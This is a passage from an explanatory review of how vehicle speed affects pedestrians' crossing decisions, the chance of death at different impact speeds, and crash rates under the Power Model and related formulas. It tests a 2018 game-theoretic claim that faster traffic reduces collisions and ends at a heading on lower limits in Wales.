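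The result also depends on keeping the hourly flow of cars constant. If each kilometre of road holds 12 cars at every speed, more cars pass per hour at higher speeds, and total conflicts rise from 18 per 100 crossings at 30 km/h to 35 at 70 km/h. Higher speed does not prevent many collisions by itself in either version, so a large fall in collisions would have to come from people's decisions.

### What people do when the time gap is the same

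In most of the experiments that kept the time gap constant, people were *more* willing to cross in front of a faster car.

Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, asked people of different ages to judge whether they could cross in front of approaching cars. When they had limited time to decide, every age group accepted shorter time gaps when the cars were going faster. They made many unsafe decisions in front of fast cars and missed many chances to cross in front of slow ones. Without the time limit, young people chose the same time gap regardless of speed.

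The most detailed data come from a simulator at the University of Leeds, where participants walk through a virtual street projected around them. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 60 people could cross a 3.5-metre lane between two cars. The cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph (about 40, 48 or 56 km/h), with 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds between them. Across 4,270 trials, people crossed more often when the gap was longer and also when the cars were faster. Tian's team had already reported this effect in 2022.

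A smaller experiment tested a wider range of speeds. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* uses data from 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The cars travelled at 25 or 50 km/h and started 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away. More people accepted the two longer gaps when the car was faster, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.057 and 0.077). The timing of their decisions gave stronger evidence, as people pressed the button significantly earlier for the faster car at 4.6 seconds.

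Observations on real streets seem to show the opposite. *Wait or cross?* lists seven studies, most based on video of real streets, in which people were less likely to accept a gap when vehicles approached faster. Cai, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning*, analysed 1,644 observations from four intersections in Dalian, China. In their fitted model, the chance of crossing also fell with vehicle speed, and it rose with distance.

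At least part of this conflict probably comes from what each analysis holds constant. Cai and colleagues' model includes speed and distance separately, so its speed effect compares fast and slow cars at the same distance. The timing model also predicts less crossing in front of the faster car in that comparison, because it would arrive sooner. Traffic in Dalian was also slower at rush hour, when more people wanted to cross, so the street data mix the effects of speed and time of day. A street study that controlled for the time gap and still found less crossing at higher speeds would be evidence against the simulator results.

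Two papers describe one of the main experiments, a 2014 study by Tibor Petzoldt, differently. *Wait or cross?* lists it among studies in which higher speed reduced gap acceptance. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* cites it as evidence that people accept more gaps in front of faster cars when the time gap is the same. Both descriptions could be right if they refer to different comparisons.

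### Why a faster car can seem safer

**People may judge by distance.** When two cars are the same number of seconds away, the faster one is farther off, so it may seem safer. Petzoldt described the speed effect as a bias in which people rely on distance when they should judge arrival time. *Crossing roads safely* compared adults aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75 in a simulator and found that all three groups chose gaps mainly by distance and less by arrival time.

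**They may respond to how fast the car seems to grow.** An approaching car takes up more and more of a person's field of view, an effect that psychologists call looming. Tian and colleagues measure it as the rate at which the car's visual angle increases. For a car of width w at distance Z, this is

looming rate = wv/(Z² + w²/4)

Unless the car is very close, this is almost the same as wv/Z². At a fixed distance, looming therefore increases in proportion to speed. At a fixed time gap T, however, Z = vT, so looming is about w/(vT²) and decreases as speed rises. The same visual cue can therefore make people more cautious around faster cars at a given distance but less cautious at a given time gap.

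Tian and colleagues fitted the Leeds data with a formula in which the chance of crossing depends only on the looming rate. It matched the observed acceptance rates to within about five percentage points on average. The figures below are calculated from their published coefficients.

| Chance of accepting the gap | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 3 seconds away | 18% | 25% | 31% |
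| Car 40 metres away | 32% | 24% | 19% |

The same formula predicts that the same people will cross more readily in front of faster vehicles if the time until the vehicle arrives is held constant, and less readily if its distance is held constant. It is therefore plausible that the simulator and street results reflect the same behaviour.

**The speed effect may be a sensible response to imprecise vision.** *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* makes this case using a simulated pedestrian that learned when to cross by trial and error. It earned 20 points for crossing safely, lost 20 for a collision and received a small penalty for waiting. The researchers compared versions with and without two human traits, imprecise vision and a dislike of looming.

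The simulated pedestrian took every safe gap immediately when it had perfect vision and no dislike of looming. When the researchers added imprecise vision, it became more likely to cross in front of the faster car when the time gap was the same. Adding only a dislike of looming did not produce this effect. The version with both traits matched people's behaviour best, and its average crossing times were within 0.34 seconds of theirs.

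The failure of the looming-only version does not refute Tian and colleagues, because the two teams measure looming differently. The looming-only version gave the simulated pedestrian an aversion to the growth of the car's image *relative to its current size*. This is roughly one divided by the time gap, so it is about the same for two cars that are the same number of seconds away. Tian and colleagues use the absolute rate of growth, which does differ between those cars.

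The researchers also say that they cannot fully explain why imprecise vision produces the speed effect. Their best guess is that, at the same time gap, people's estimates of arrival time are more scattered for a slow car than for a fast one, which makes it sensible to be more careful with the slow car. What counts as "optimal" also depends on the scoring, and few people would value getting across a road as highly as avoiding being hit.

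A later model gives collisions more weight and still reproduces the effect. Wang, Ebel and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian in CARLA, a driving simulator for testing AVs. The pedestrian earned 40 points for crossing and lost 120 for a collision, and it could walk, run, stop or step back. It accepted more gaps in front of faster cars than slower ones with the same arrival time, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

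None of these models fully explains how people choose gaps, partly because each decision depends on the gaps that came before. In another Leeds experiment, 60 people faced a stream of cars at a constant 30 mph. In one sequence, 27.9% of them accepted the first 3-second gap, but only 10.5% accepted the next and 8.1% the one after that. Tian and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that people avoid a gap that looks no safer than one they have already rejected, or no safer than the next one.

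### Age and eyesight

Older people seem to rely on distance more than young people do. In Lobjois and Cavallo's experiment without a time limit, older participants still accepted shorter time gaps at higher speeds, while young ones did not. *The role of perceptual, cognitive and motor abilities in street-crossing decisions* cites earlier research showing that, as a result, older pedestrians make many unsafe decisions when cars are fast and miss many opportunities to cross when cars are slow.

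Older adults also try to compensate for walking more slowly. In *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior*, where participants walked across an experimental road, older adults chose longer gaps on average and set off sooner than younger ones. This may not be enough, because in *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians*, a virtual-reality study of 18 younger and 18 older adults, the older group crossed less safely and spent more time looking at the ground.

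Distraction can matter as much as poor judgement of speed. In *Perceptions of Speed and Risk*, Butler, Lord and Fitzpatrick (2016) asked 85 people aged 70 to 90 to leave the smallest gap they considered safe when crossing in front of a foam and aluminium car, which was pulled along a track at 0.7 metres per second. When people had nothing else to do, the car hit nobody. When they had to sort coloured balls while waiting, nine would have been hit if the experimenter had not stopped the car, and another eleven had to turn back. The car always travelled at the same speed, so the experiment does not show whether distracted people fare better or worse in faster traffic.

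Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, compared 18 people who had lost half or a quarter of their field of view after a brain injury with 18 people who had normal vision and 18 who saw a simulated version of the same loss. All three groups accepted shorter gaps when the virtual cars travelled at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, and had less time to spare when they reached the far side. Losing part of the visual field made crossing slower at some speeds, but the groups did not differ in the gaps they chose or in how many people had a collision.

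### Crossing in front of automated vehicles

Research on automated vehicles has so far covered trust more than speed. *Wait or cross?* showed 603 people a virtual line of automated trucks and asked when they would cross. On average, participants watched five gaps before starting to cross and accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk influenced their choices most, and people who trusted automated trucks more perceived less risk. If trust grows as AVs become familiar, people may accept shorter gaps in front of them at every speed.

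Pedestrians can take an AV's slowing as a signal, whether or not its designers intend it as one. In the headset experiment with 20 people, some of the cars braked to let the participant cross. When a braking car started 2.3 seconds away, people crossed earlier if it had approached at 25 km/h than at 50 km/h. When it started 6.9 seconds away, they crossed earlier in front of the faster car. The researchers suggest that people treat a low speed near the crossing as a sign of yielding, but judge distant cars in the usual way.

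This is the best experimental support for the idea that slow vehicles encourage people to step out, but the cars in the experiment were stopping. An AV that approaches slowly without stopping could give the same impression, and the experiment does not show how many people would step out in front of it.

Designers can make it clearer that a car is yielding. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, used data from a Leeds experiment in which some yielding cars showed a cyan light around the windscreen, which participants knew to mean "I am yielding". They also modelled how people change their walking speed in response to a car, as a trade-off between saving time and saving effort. Models that cover only the decision to cross leave out these speed changes. Earlier studies found that people walk faster after accepting a short gap, which restores some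 of the safety margin.

There is still little data from real streets. In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) studied 137 pedestrians who crossed in front of cars carrying AV sensors in Boston and Singapore. The pedestrians were slightly less likely to speed up when the car was approaching faster. But the researchers' model correctly predicted whether pedestrians would speed up or slow down only 58% of the time, little better than chance. The data also exclude everyone who decided to wait, so they cannot show whether speed discourages people from crossing.

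### From crossings to collisions

The experiments mostly count decisions to cross, and a crossing leads to a collision only if the car arrives before the person has finished. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to cross the 3.5-metre lane in the Leeds simulator, so a 2-second gap is too short unless the person hurries or the car slows. According to Tian and colleagues' formula, about 4% of people would accept a 2-second gap at 25 mph and 7% at 35 mph, so nearly twice as many would make this dangerous crossing in front of the faster car.

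At equal distances, fewer people cross in front of the faster car, but those who do have less time. A car 40 metres away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 25 mph, which leaves a pedestrian about 1.1 seconds to spare. At 35 mph it arrives in just under 2.6 seconds, which leaves less than a tenth of a second. The share who cross falls from 32% to 19%, but a stumble or brief hesitation that would be harmless at 25 mph could be fatal at 35 mph. Whether collisions fall depends on how often people are delayed by a second or less, which gap-acceptance data don't measure.

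Postuma and colleagues found that 17 of 54 participants had at least one virtual collision in four crossings at 30 km/h, compared with 21 of 53 at 50 km/h. They did not test this difference statistically, and it is small enough to be due to chance. Everyone also did the slower trials first, so practice or growing confidence could have affected the result. The result is weak evidence that faster cars cause collisions, and it gives no sign that they prevent them.

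A third of participants were hit within four virtual crossings, which would not happen on a real street. People in a headset know that a mistake cannot hurt them, and the researchers had asked them to cross at the first safe opportunity. Postuma and colleagues also cite research showing that people choose more unsafe gaps in virtual reality than in real life, especially when cars are fast, possibly because virtual speed is hard to perceive. Simulators may therefore exaggerate the effect that these experiments report. They are useful for showing which cues people respond to, because researchers can change speed while keeping the time gap the same, but they are a poor guide to how many people would take a given gap in front of a real car.

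The claim that higher speeds reduce collisions is therefore weakest on an open street where people can see traffic coming and the same number of cars pass each hour whatever their speed. The time gaps between cars are then similar at every speed, and most of the experimental evidence suggests that pedestrians would take more risks with faster cars. The claim is more plausible where a car comes into view at a short, fixed distance, or where people mistake a slow approach for an offer to yield. Even then, the slower car needs less room to stop, so the extra people who step out in front of it would lead to more collisions only if its driver or software often failed to brake in time.

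## The chance of death at different impact speeds

Faster traffic would cause fewer deaths only if collisions fell by a larger factor than the chance of death in each collision rose. In Michieli and Badia's 2018 game, half of collisions at 45 km/h and nearly all of those at 70 km/h were fatal, based on figures from a 2004 World Health Organization report. Later studies put the chance of death at roughly 5% to 20% at 45 km/h and 35% to 76% at 70 km/h. The older figures were probably too high because the research behind them included too many fatal crashes.

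### How researchers estimate the curve

Researchers start with crashes that investigators have examined closely enough to estimate the impact speed. According to Rosén and Sander's *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, about 85% of the pedestrian reconstructions in a large German crash database calculate this speed as √(2bd), where d is the distance the car travelled while braking after the impact and b is its estimated braking rate. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops 20 metres past the point of impact was travelling at about 60 km/h when it hit the person.

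Each case then consists of a speed and an outcome, death or survival. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to these cases by logistic regression:

chance of death = 1/(1 + e^−(α + βv))

Here v is the impact speed, and researchers choose α and β to make the observed deaths and survivals as probable as possible. Rosén and Sander had data on 490 people aged 15 or over, 36 of whom died, and found α = −6.9 and β = 0.090 with speed in km/h. At 50 km/h the formula gives about an 8% chance of death.

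β sets how steeply the risk rises. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death (the number of deaths per survivor) by e^0.090, or about 1.09. α moves the whole curve towards higher or lower speeds.

Rosén and Sander found that random errors in the estimated speeds, which they think are typically about 15% of the true speed, make the fitted curve somewhat too flat. The true risk would then be a little lower than the curve at low speeds and a little higher at high speeds.

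### Why early curves ran too high

Investigators are much more likely to examine a fatal collision than one that causes only bruises. If a death is k times as likely as a survivor to be included in a sample, the estimated odds of death will be k times too high at every speed. At 50 km/h, Rosén and Sander's curve gives about one death for every 11 survivors. A sample that over-represented deaths tenfold would contain ten deaths for every 11 survivors, and the estimated risk would be 48% instead of 8%.

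Errors of about this size seem to have been common. According to Rosén and Sander, older studies put a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h between 40% and 90%, while newer ones put it at about 10%. *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed* (Rosén, Stigson and Sander, 2011) found that every paper written before 2000 used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries.

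The usual correction is to weight the cases to match national statistics. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, did this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity, using data on 422 pedestrians struck by vehicles between 1994 and 1998. In the sample, 15.6% died, compared with 8.3% nationally. Tefft therefore gave each death a weight of about 108 and each person with minor or no injuries a weight of about 265. The weighting raised the speed at which half of pedestrians die from 63 to 68 km/h, and the speed at which 10% die from 31 to 37 km/h.

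The weighting is only as accurate as the national statistics behind it. If police never hear about many minor collisions, the weighted curve still overstates the risk of death. Tefft tested this by assuming that 50% more people had minor or no injuries, and 10% more had incapacitating injuries, than the statistics recorded. The speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% then rose again, to 42 km/h.

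Some publications still cite high estimates of the risk of death that research has since corrected. NHTSA's *Literature Review on Vehicle Travel Speeds and Pedestrian Injuries*, from the US road safety regulator, estimated that 40% of pedestrians struck at 30 mph (48 km/h) die, as do 80% of those struck at 40 mph (64 km/h). *Intelligent CCTV for Urban Design* (2026), a paper on measuring traffic with cameras, gives a risk of more than 80% at 40 mph.

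### Old and new figures compared

*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives the most comprehensive pooled estimate, combining 15 studies of pedestrian deaths from six countries. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives a newer American curve, based on 202 crashes, nearly all from 2015 to 2022. Monfort and Mueller work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

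The table shows the impact speed, in km/h, at which the chance of death reaches each level. The Rosén and Sander column comes from their formula, and the 25% figure for Hussain and colleagues is interpolated.

| Chance of death | 2018 game | Tefft | Hussain and colleagues | Rosén and Sander | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 37 | 37 | 52 | 50 |
| 25% | – | 51 | 48 | 64 | 59 |
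| 50% | 45 | 68 | 59 | 77 | 68 |
| 75% | – | 80 | 69 | 89 | 77 |
| 90% | – | 93 | 80 | 101 | 86 |

All four later curves are well below the game's figures, though they differ a good deal from each other. The pooled curve is probably too high, because only four of its 15 studies of deaths weighted their data. Hussain and colleagues say that weighting made little difference, because the studies that used it found almost the same increase in the odds of death per km/h. But a sample with too many deaths at every speed has the right value of β and the wrong value of α, so comparing these increases would not reveal the bias. Hussain and colleagues also reasonably doubt whether the weights suit the sample, since nobody knows how deaths nationally are spread across impact speeds.

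Other weighted European estimates are closer to the two right-hand columns. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review, cites a 2010 study that put the risk of death at 7% at 48 km/h and 31% at 64 km/h. Monfort and Mueller cite a 2022 German study in which the risk reached 10% at 56 km/h.

A collision that is unlikely to kill can still cause serious injury. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), which summarises Monfort and Mueller's results, a person struck at 20 mph (32 km/h) has a 1% chance of dying but an 18% chance of a serious injury, such as a broken bone that protrudes through the skin.

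### Age and vehicle height

**Older people die at lower speeds.** Tefft found that a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph (40 km/h) faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph (56 km/h). For death alone, the difference in speed was 10.4 mph (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 15.4). Monfort and Mueller's formula implies a smaller difference of about 6 mph, and their estimated effect of age on deaths fell just short of statistical significance.

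A single curve therefore describes an average group of pedestrians, and the same traffic would be deadlier outside a care home than outside a university. Neither American study covers children under 15, so their curves should not be used to judge speeds near a primary school.

**Tall vehicles do more damage.** Monfort and Mueller found that the front edge of the bonnet was 75 cm high on the median car in their sample and 109 cm high on the median pickup. A high front end strikes an adult's torso and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. A low front end is more likely to roll the person onto the bonnet.

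At the sample's average impact speed of 43 km/h, the chance of at least a serious injury was 29% for the median car and 60% for the median pickup. Height mattered more at higher speeds. As impact speed increased from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk rose from 9% to 52% for the car and from 11% to 91% for the pickup.

The estimated risk of death at 43 km/h was 2.7% with the car and 12% with the pickup. Driving the car about 13 km/h faster would have a similar effect, but the difference between the vehicles was not statistically significant (p = 0.153). Tefft also found a higher risk of death from pickups, vans and SUVs, equivalent to a car travelling 4.1 mph (about 7 km/h) faster, but that result could be due to chance too. Both studies found a significant effect on serious or severe injuries, so an effect on deaths is likely, though its size is uncertain.

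Vehicle height may also explain why American and German curves differ. When Monfort and Mueller calculated a curve for the median American car alone, it was close to the German one.

### Impact speed, travel speed and speed limits

All these curves use impact speed. Using the travel speed or the speed limit instead overstates the risk if the driver brakes before hitting the person, and using the limit understates it if the driver was speeding.

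In crashes that do happen, the impact speed is often only slightly lower than the travel speed. The Road Safety Foundation cites German data in which cars had slowed by an average of only 6 km/h before hitting a pedestrian. This average excludes collisions that braking prevented, so it is a poor measure of how much braking helps overall.

Some published figures are based on driving speed as if it were impact speed. SWOV reports that on roads with a 50 km/h limit, a collision with a vehicle driving at 70 km/h is 325% more likely to be fatal than one with a vehicle keeping to the limit. Entering 50 and 70 km/h as impact speeds in Rosén and Sander's formula gives an increase of 326%, so SWOV's figure seems to assume that neither vehicle brakes before the collision.

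Researchers can also relate deaths directly to travel speed. *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?* used speeds measured at Swedish crash sites and found that the risk of death was related to both the average travel speed and the pedestrian's age. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) plot the resulting curve beside one for impact speed and attribute the difference to braking.

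### Why people die on roads with moderate limits

In the United States, 33% of pedestrian deaths occur on roads with limits below 40 mph (64 km/h), and 63% on roads with limits below 50 mph (80 km/h), according to Smart Growth America's *Pedestrian deaths often occur at "safe speeds"* (2024). For deaths of people inside vehicles, the shares are 18% and 40%.

Part of the reason is that speeds that seem moderate to drivers are dangerous for pedestrians. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a struck pedestrian's chance of death is 19% at 35 mph and nearly 40% at 40 mph. Roads with these limits also often run through areas where many people walk.

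Low-speed collisions add to the death toll because they are so common. In Tefft's sample, vehicles struck 341 of the 422 people at less than 30 mph (48 km/h). Only about one in 15 of these people died, but they made up 23 of the 66 deaths, or about a third.

Smart Growth America says that police reported speeding in 7% of US pedestrian deaths and a speed above the limit in another 8%. The driver was within the limit in at least 29%. Records for the other deaths are incomplete, so the true share of speeding drivers could be much higher.

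### How far collisions would have to fall

The table below shows how much collisions would have to fall to offset the rise in lethality under each curve. It treats travel speed as impact speed, as the 2018 game does. The percentages for Tefft are interpolated from published points, and most of the others are calculated from the fitted curves.

| Source of lethality | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 70 km/h | Fall in collisions that keeps deaths level, 45 to 70 km/h | The same, 30 to 70 km/h |
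|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 game | 10% | 50% | 99% | 49% | 90% |
| Tefft | 7% | 16% | 54% | 70% | 87% |
| Hussain and colleagues | 5% | 20% | 76% | 74% | 93% |
| Rosén and Sander | 1.5% | 5.5% | 35% | 85% | 96% |
| Monfort and Mueller | 0.9% | 5.6% | 56% | 90% | 98% |

Under the old figures, collisions would have to fall by more than 90% between 30 and 70 km/h for total deaths to fall. Under the newer ones, that threshold is between 87% and 98%, depending on the curve. All four newer curves give a lower chance of death per collision, but three of them increase the ratio of the risk at 70 km/h to the risk at 30 km/h, because they reduce the risk at 30 km/h by a larger factor.

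The change is greatest at higher speeds. With the old figures, halving the number of collisions between 45 and 70 km/h was enough to reduce deaths, because the chance of death could rise by only another 50 percentage points. With the newer figures, the number of collisions would have to fall by at least 70%.

The 98% figure depends on a very small risk at 30 km/h, which 202 crashes are too few to estimate precisely. If the risk rose as slowly with speed as Monfort and Mueller's confidence interval allows, and still reached 50% at 68 km/h, the figure would be about 93%. If every car braked and slowed by 6 km/h before impact, however, the figure for Hussain and colleagues would rise from 93% to about 96%.

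In the cyclist game, the choice of lethality curve can determine whether deaths rise or fall as speed increases. When both sides' penalties double at each step in speed, collisions fall by 92% between 30 and 70 km/h. Over that range, deaths fall by about a quarter with the old lethality figures and by about 40% with Tefft's, but rise by about a sixth with the pooled curve and more than fourfold with Monfort and Mueller's. All four results use the same penalties, although people who knew the newer figures might fear a collision less.

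Measured changes in crossing behaviour are much smaller than those in the game. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted to their simulator data predicts that the share of people who cross in front of a car 40 metres away falls by only about 40% when the car's speed rises from 25 to 35 mph. To keep deaths level over that range, collisions would have to fall by 64% on Tefft's curve and by 83% on Monfort and Mueller's. The faster car also needs more distance to stop for those who do cross, so collisions would probably fall by less than 40%, if they fell at all.

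## What happens to crashes and deaths when traffic speeds change

When average traffic speed rises on a road, injury crashes usually become more common, and deaths rise by a larger percentage. In Michieli and Badia's game-theoretic model, by contrast, collisions fall as speed rises.

The evidence comes mainly from studies that compare crashes on the same roads before and after a change in the speed limit or its enforcement. Pedestrians and cyclists can react to the new speeds, so the results reflect any extra caution they take around faster traffic. But these studies generally count all injury crashes together, so a fall in pedestrian collisions could go unnoticed if crashes between vehicles rose by more.

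### Two formulas for the effect of speed

The best-known formula is the Power Model, which Nilsson developed from Swedish trials of different speed limits:

crashes after = crashes before × (V₁/V₀)^α

V₀ and V₁ are the mean speeds before and after the change. Nilsson set the exponent α at 2 for injury crashes and 4 for fatal ones. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and Nilsson assumed that the number of injury crashes and the chance that an injury crash is fatal both grow in the same proportion. Multiplying the two squares gives the fourth power for fatal crashes.

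The exponent for fatal crashes is therefore the exponent for injury crashes plus the exponent for the share of those crashes that are fatal. Crashes would fall as speed rises only if their exponent were negative.

In Sweden, crashes increased when speed limits were raised and decreased when they were lowered. In trials between 1967 and 1972 that raised limits from 90 to 110 km/h, injury crashes rose by 30% and fatal crashes by 50%. On comparison roads that stayed at 90 km/h, injury crashes rose by 3% and fatal crashes fell by 6%.

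In 1979, Sweden cut some speed limits from 110 to 90 km/h to save energy, and mean speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. Injury crashes fell by 25% and fatal crashes by 52%. The Power Model predicted falls of 20% and 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in fatal crashes is wide, from 10% to 90%.

*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combines 31 estimates for injury crashes and 18 for deaths, all from studies published after 2000. It leaves out speed humps and other physical changes to roads, so that speed is the main thing that changed. Its best estimates of the exponent are 3.9 for injury crashes and 5.5 for deaths.

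They also fitted an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the change in km/h instead of the percentage change:

crashes after = crashes before × e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

Their best values of β are 0.06 for injury crashes and 0.08 for deaths.

If mean speed falls from 50 to 45 km/h, deaths fall by 44% under the Power Model (0.9^5.5 ≈ 0.56) and by 33% under the exponential model (e^(−0.08 × 5) ≈ 0.67). The table adds a calculation with older exponents for urban and residential roads.

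| Model | Change in injury crashes | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Power Model, 2019 exponents | −34% | −44% |
| Exponential model, 2019 coefficients | −26% | −33% |
| Power Model, older exponents for towns | −12% | −27% |

Deaths fall more than injury crashes in every row, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the estimates are combined. A simple weighted average of the estimates that Elvik and colleagues collected gives exponents of 2.4 for injury crashes and 4.4 for deaths. They got the higher exponents in the table by grouping the estimates by initial speed and fitting a curve through the groups.

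### Weaker effects in towns

The exponents for towns come from a larger and older collection of studies. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) gathered 526 estimates from 115 studies and found smaller effects in urban areas. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) lists the resulting exponents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

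| Outcome | Rural roads and motorways | Urban and residential roads |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4.6 (4.0 to 5.2) | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) |
| Fatal crashes | 4.1 (2.9 to 5.3) | 2.6 (0.3 to 4.9) |
| Injury crashes | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Damage-only crashes | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |

All the best estimates are positive, even for crashes that only damage vehicles, so they provide no evidence that higher speed prevents minor crashes.

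The difference between towns and rural roads has a simple explanation under the exponential model. A 10% cut in speed removes 10 km/h at 100 km/h but only 3 km/h at 30 km/h. For a small change in speed, the model gives the same result as a Power Model with an exponent of β × V. For deaths, that exponent is 8 at 100 km/h, 4 at 50 km/h and 2.4 at 30 km/h.

There is little direct evidence at the speeds where cars and pedestrians mix most. Only two of the 18 newer estimates for deaths start from a mean speed of 60 km/h or less. In Elvik's 2013 analysis, 17 estimates for injury crashes start from between 30 and 40 km/h. Their average exponent is 1.12, with a standard error of 0.76, which is compatible with no effect.

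Elvik and colleagues think the effect of speed may be growing, because newer cars can avoid a crash at 50 km/h that they could not avoid at 55. They cite exponents of 1.4 to 1.5 in British studies from 2004 and 2005, about 6.5 in an Australian study from 2007 and 10.3 in a Canadian study from 2015. But the Australian figure is for deaths, while the others are for injury crashes. The same Australian data give an exponent of about 3.8 for injury crashes. The exponents still rise over time with that figure, but four studies from three countries are weak evidence of a trend.

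Even the low urban exponent of 1.2 conflicts with the 2018 game. It implies about 70% more injury crashes at 70 km/h than at 45 km/h, whereas collisions would have to fall by at least 70% to keep deaths level on the newer lethality curves. This calculation applies the formula to a much larger change in speed than researchers have studied, but only a large error would turn the predicted increase into a decrease.

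### Faster drivers in the same traffic

Researchers can also study speed by comparing drivers who use the same roads at different speeds. Three Australian studies compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with the speeds of other cars passing the same places. Elvik and colleagues reprint the counts, including the following from the 1997 study by Kloeden's team.

| Speed | Cars that crashed | Comparison cars | Crash risk relative to 60 km/h |
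|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or less | 10 | 96 | 0.7 |
| 60 km/h | 29 | 205 | 1.0 |
| 65 km/h | 36 | 127 | 2.0 |
| 70 km/h | 20 | 34 | 4.2 |

The last column is the number of crashed cars per comparison car, divided by the same ratio at 60 km/h. Drivers at 65 km/h crashed about twice as often as those at 60 km/h, and the slowest drivers showed no sign of extra risk.

Part of the difference may come from the drivers rather than their speed. Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher, pointed out that the studies did not control for driver characteristics. If young or reckless drivers also drive faster, the table exaggerates the effect of speed.

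Elvik and colleagues re-analysed all three studies and estimated an exponential coefficient of 0.046, a little below the 0.06 for average traffic speed. They based this estimate on the share of sampled cars that had crashed. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the method probably understates the increase in risk at the highest speeds.

### Why faster roads can have fewer crashes

Comparing different roads can make higher speeds look safer. Suppose a shopping street has 20 injury crashes a year at a mean speed of 40 km/h and 22 at 42 km/h, while a dual carriageway has five at 100 km/h and six at 105 km/h. Crashes rise with speed on each road, but the dual carriageway has far fewer of them, possibly because it has a central barrier, gentle bends and no pedestrians crossing.

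Analysts can make a similar mistake by averaging speed over time. A road that is jammed every morning and clear every night has a moderate average speed. If its worst crashes happen at night, that average is lower than the speed of traffic when they happened.

Imprialou, Quddus and colleagues (2016), in *Re-visiting crash-speed relationships*, found opposite links between speed and crashes when they grouped the same crashes in two ways. The data covered crashes on England's main roads in 2012. They first compared the number of crashes on each stretch of road with average traffic conditions there, and found fewer crashes of every severity on faster stretches. When they instead grouped the crashes by road layout and by traffic conditions just before each crash, wherever it happened, higher speeds went with more crashes.

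The second method is more informative about speed because it uses conditions close to the time of the crash. But it is still an observational comparison, and the choice of grouping affects the result.

Comparisons between areas with different speed limits have the same weakness. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026) compares London boroughs with and without borough-wide 20 mph limits. Its data begin in 2020, after all six 20 mph boroughs had introduced their limits, so it presents its estimates as associations rather than effects of the policy.

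### Emptier roads, congestion and roundabouts

In the United States, police-reported crashes fell by about 22% from 2019 to 2020, while deaths rose by about 7%, according to NHTSA. That raised deaths per reported crash by about 37%. People drove about 11% fewer miles in 2020, during the pandemic, so crashes per mile fell by about 12% and deaths per mile rose by about 20%.

Drivers went faster on the emptier roads, and deaths in crashes involving speeding rose by about 17%. But there were also fewer vehicles to collide with. If crashes between vehicles rise with the square of traffic volume, as they would if each car were equally likely to meet any other, an 11% fall in traffic would reduce them by 21% even if speeds didn't change. That alone could account for most of the fall in crashes.

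Many cautious drivers also stayed at home during the pandemic, and deaths involving alcohol or unworn seat belts rose by about 14% each. Police may also have recorded fewer minor crashes. Crashes fell and deaths rose that year, but this doesn't show that higher speed prevented any crashes.

*Predicting the safety impact of a speed limit increase* (Imprialou, Quddus and Pitfield, 2016) modelled crashes on UK motorways. Fatal and serious crashes were more common at high speeds, particularly in light traffic. Crashes between vehicles that caused only slight injuries were associated with congestion.

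Vehicles in a traffic jam are slow but close together, so a moment's inattention is more likely to cause a minor collision. The model still predicted that raising the motorway limit would increase fatal and serious crashes by 6.2% to 12.1% and slight ones by 1.3% to 2.7%. Pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed on motorways, so these results don't show whether speed discourages people from crossing the road.

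Roundabouts can reduce injury crashes more than they reduce crashes overall. IIHS reports that replacing traffic lights or stop signs with roundabouts at American junctions cut injury crashes by 72% to 80% and all crashes by 35% to 47%. At some multi-lane roundabouts, injuries have fallen but minor crashes have increased, because vehicles scrape each other when drivers enter or change lanes.

Drivers approach a roundabout more slowly than a green light, which reduces the force of any crash. The roundabout's layout also turns many side-on and head-on crashes into glancing ones, so lowering speeds at the junction it replaced would not have had the same effect.

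### Lower limits in Wales

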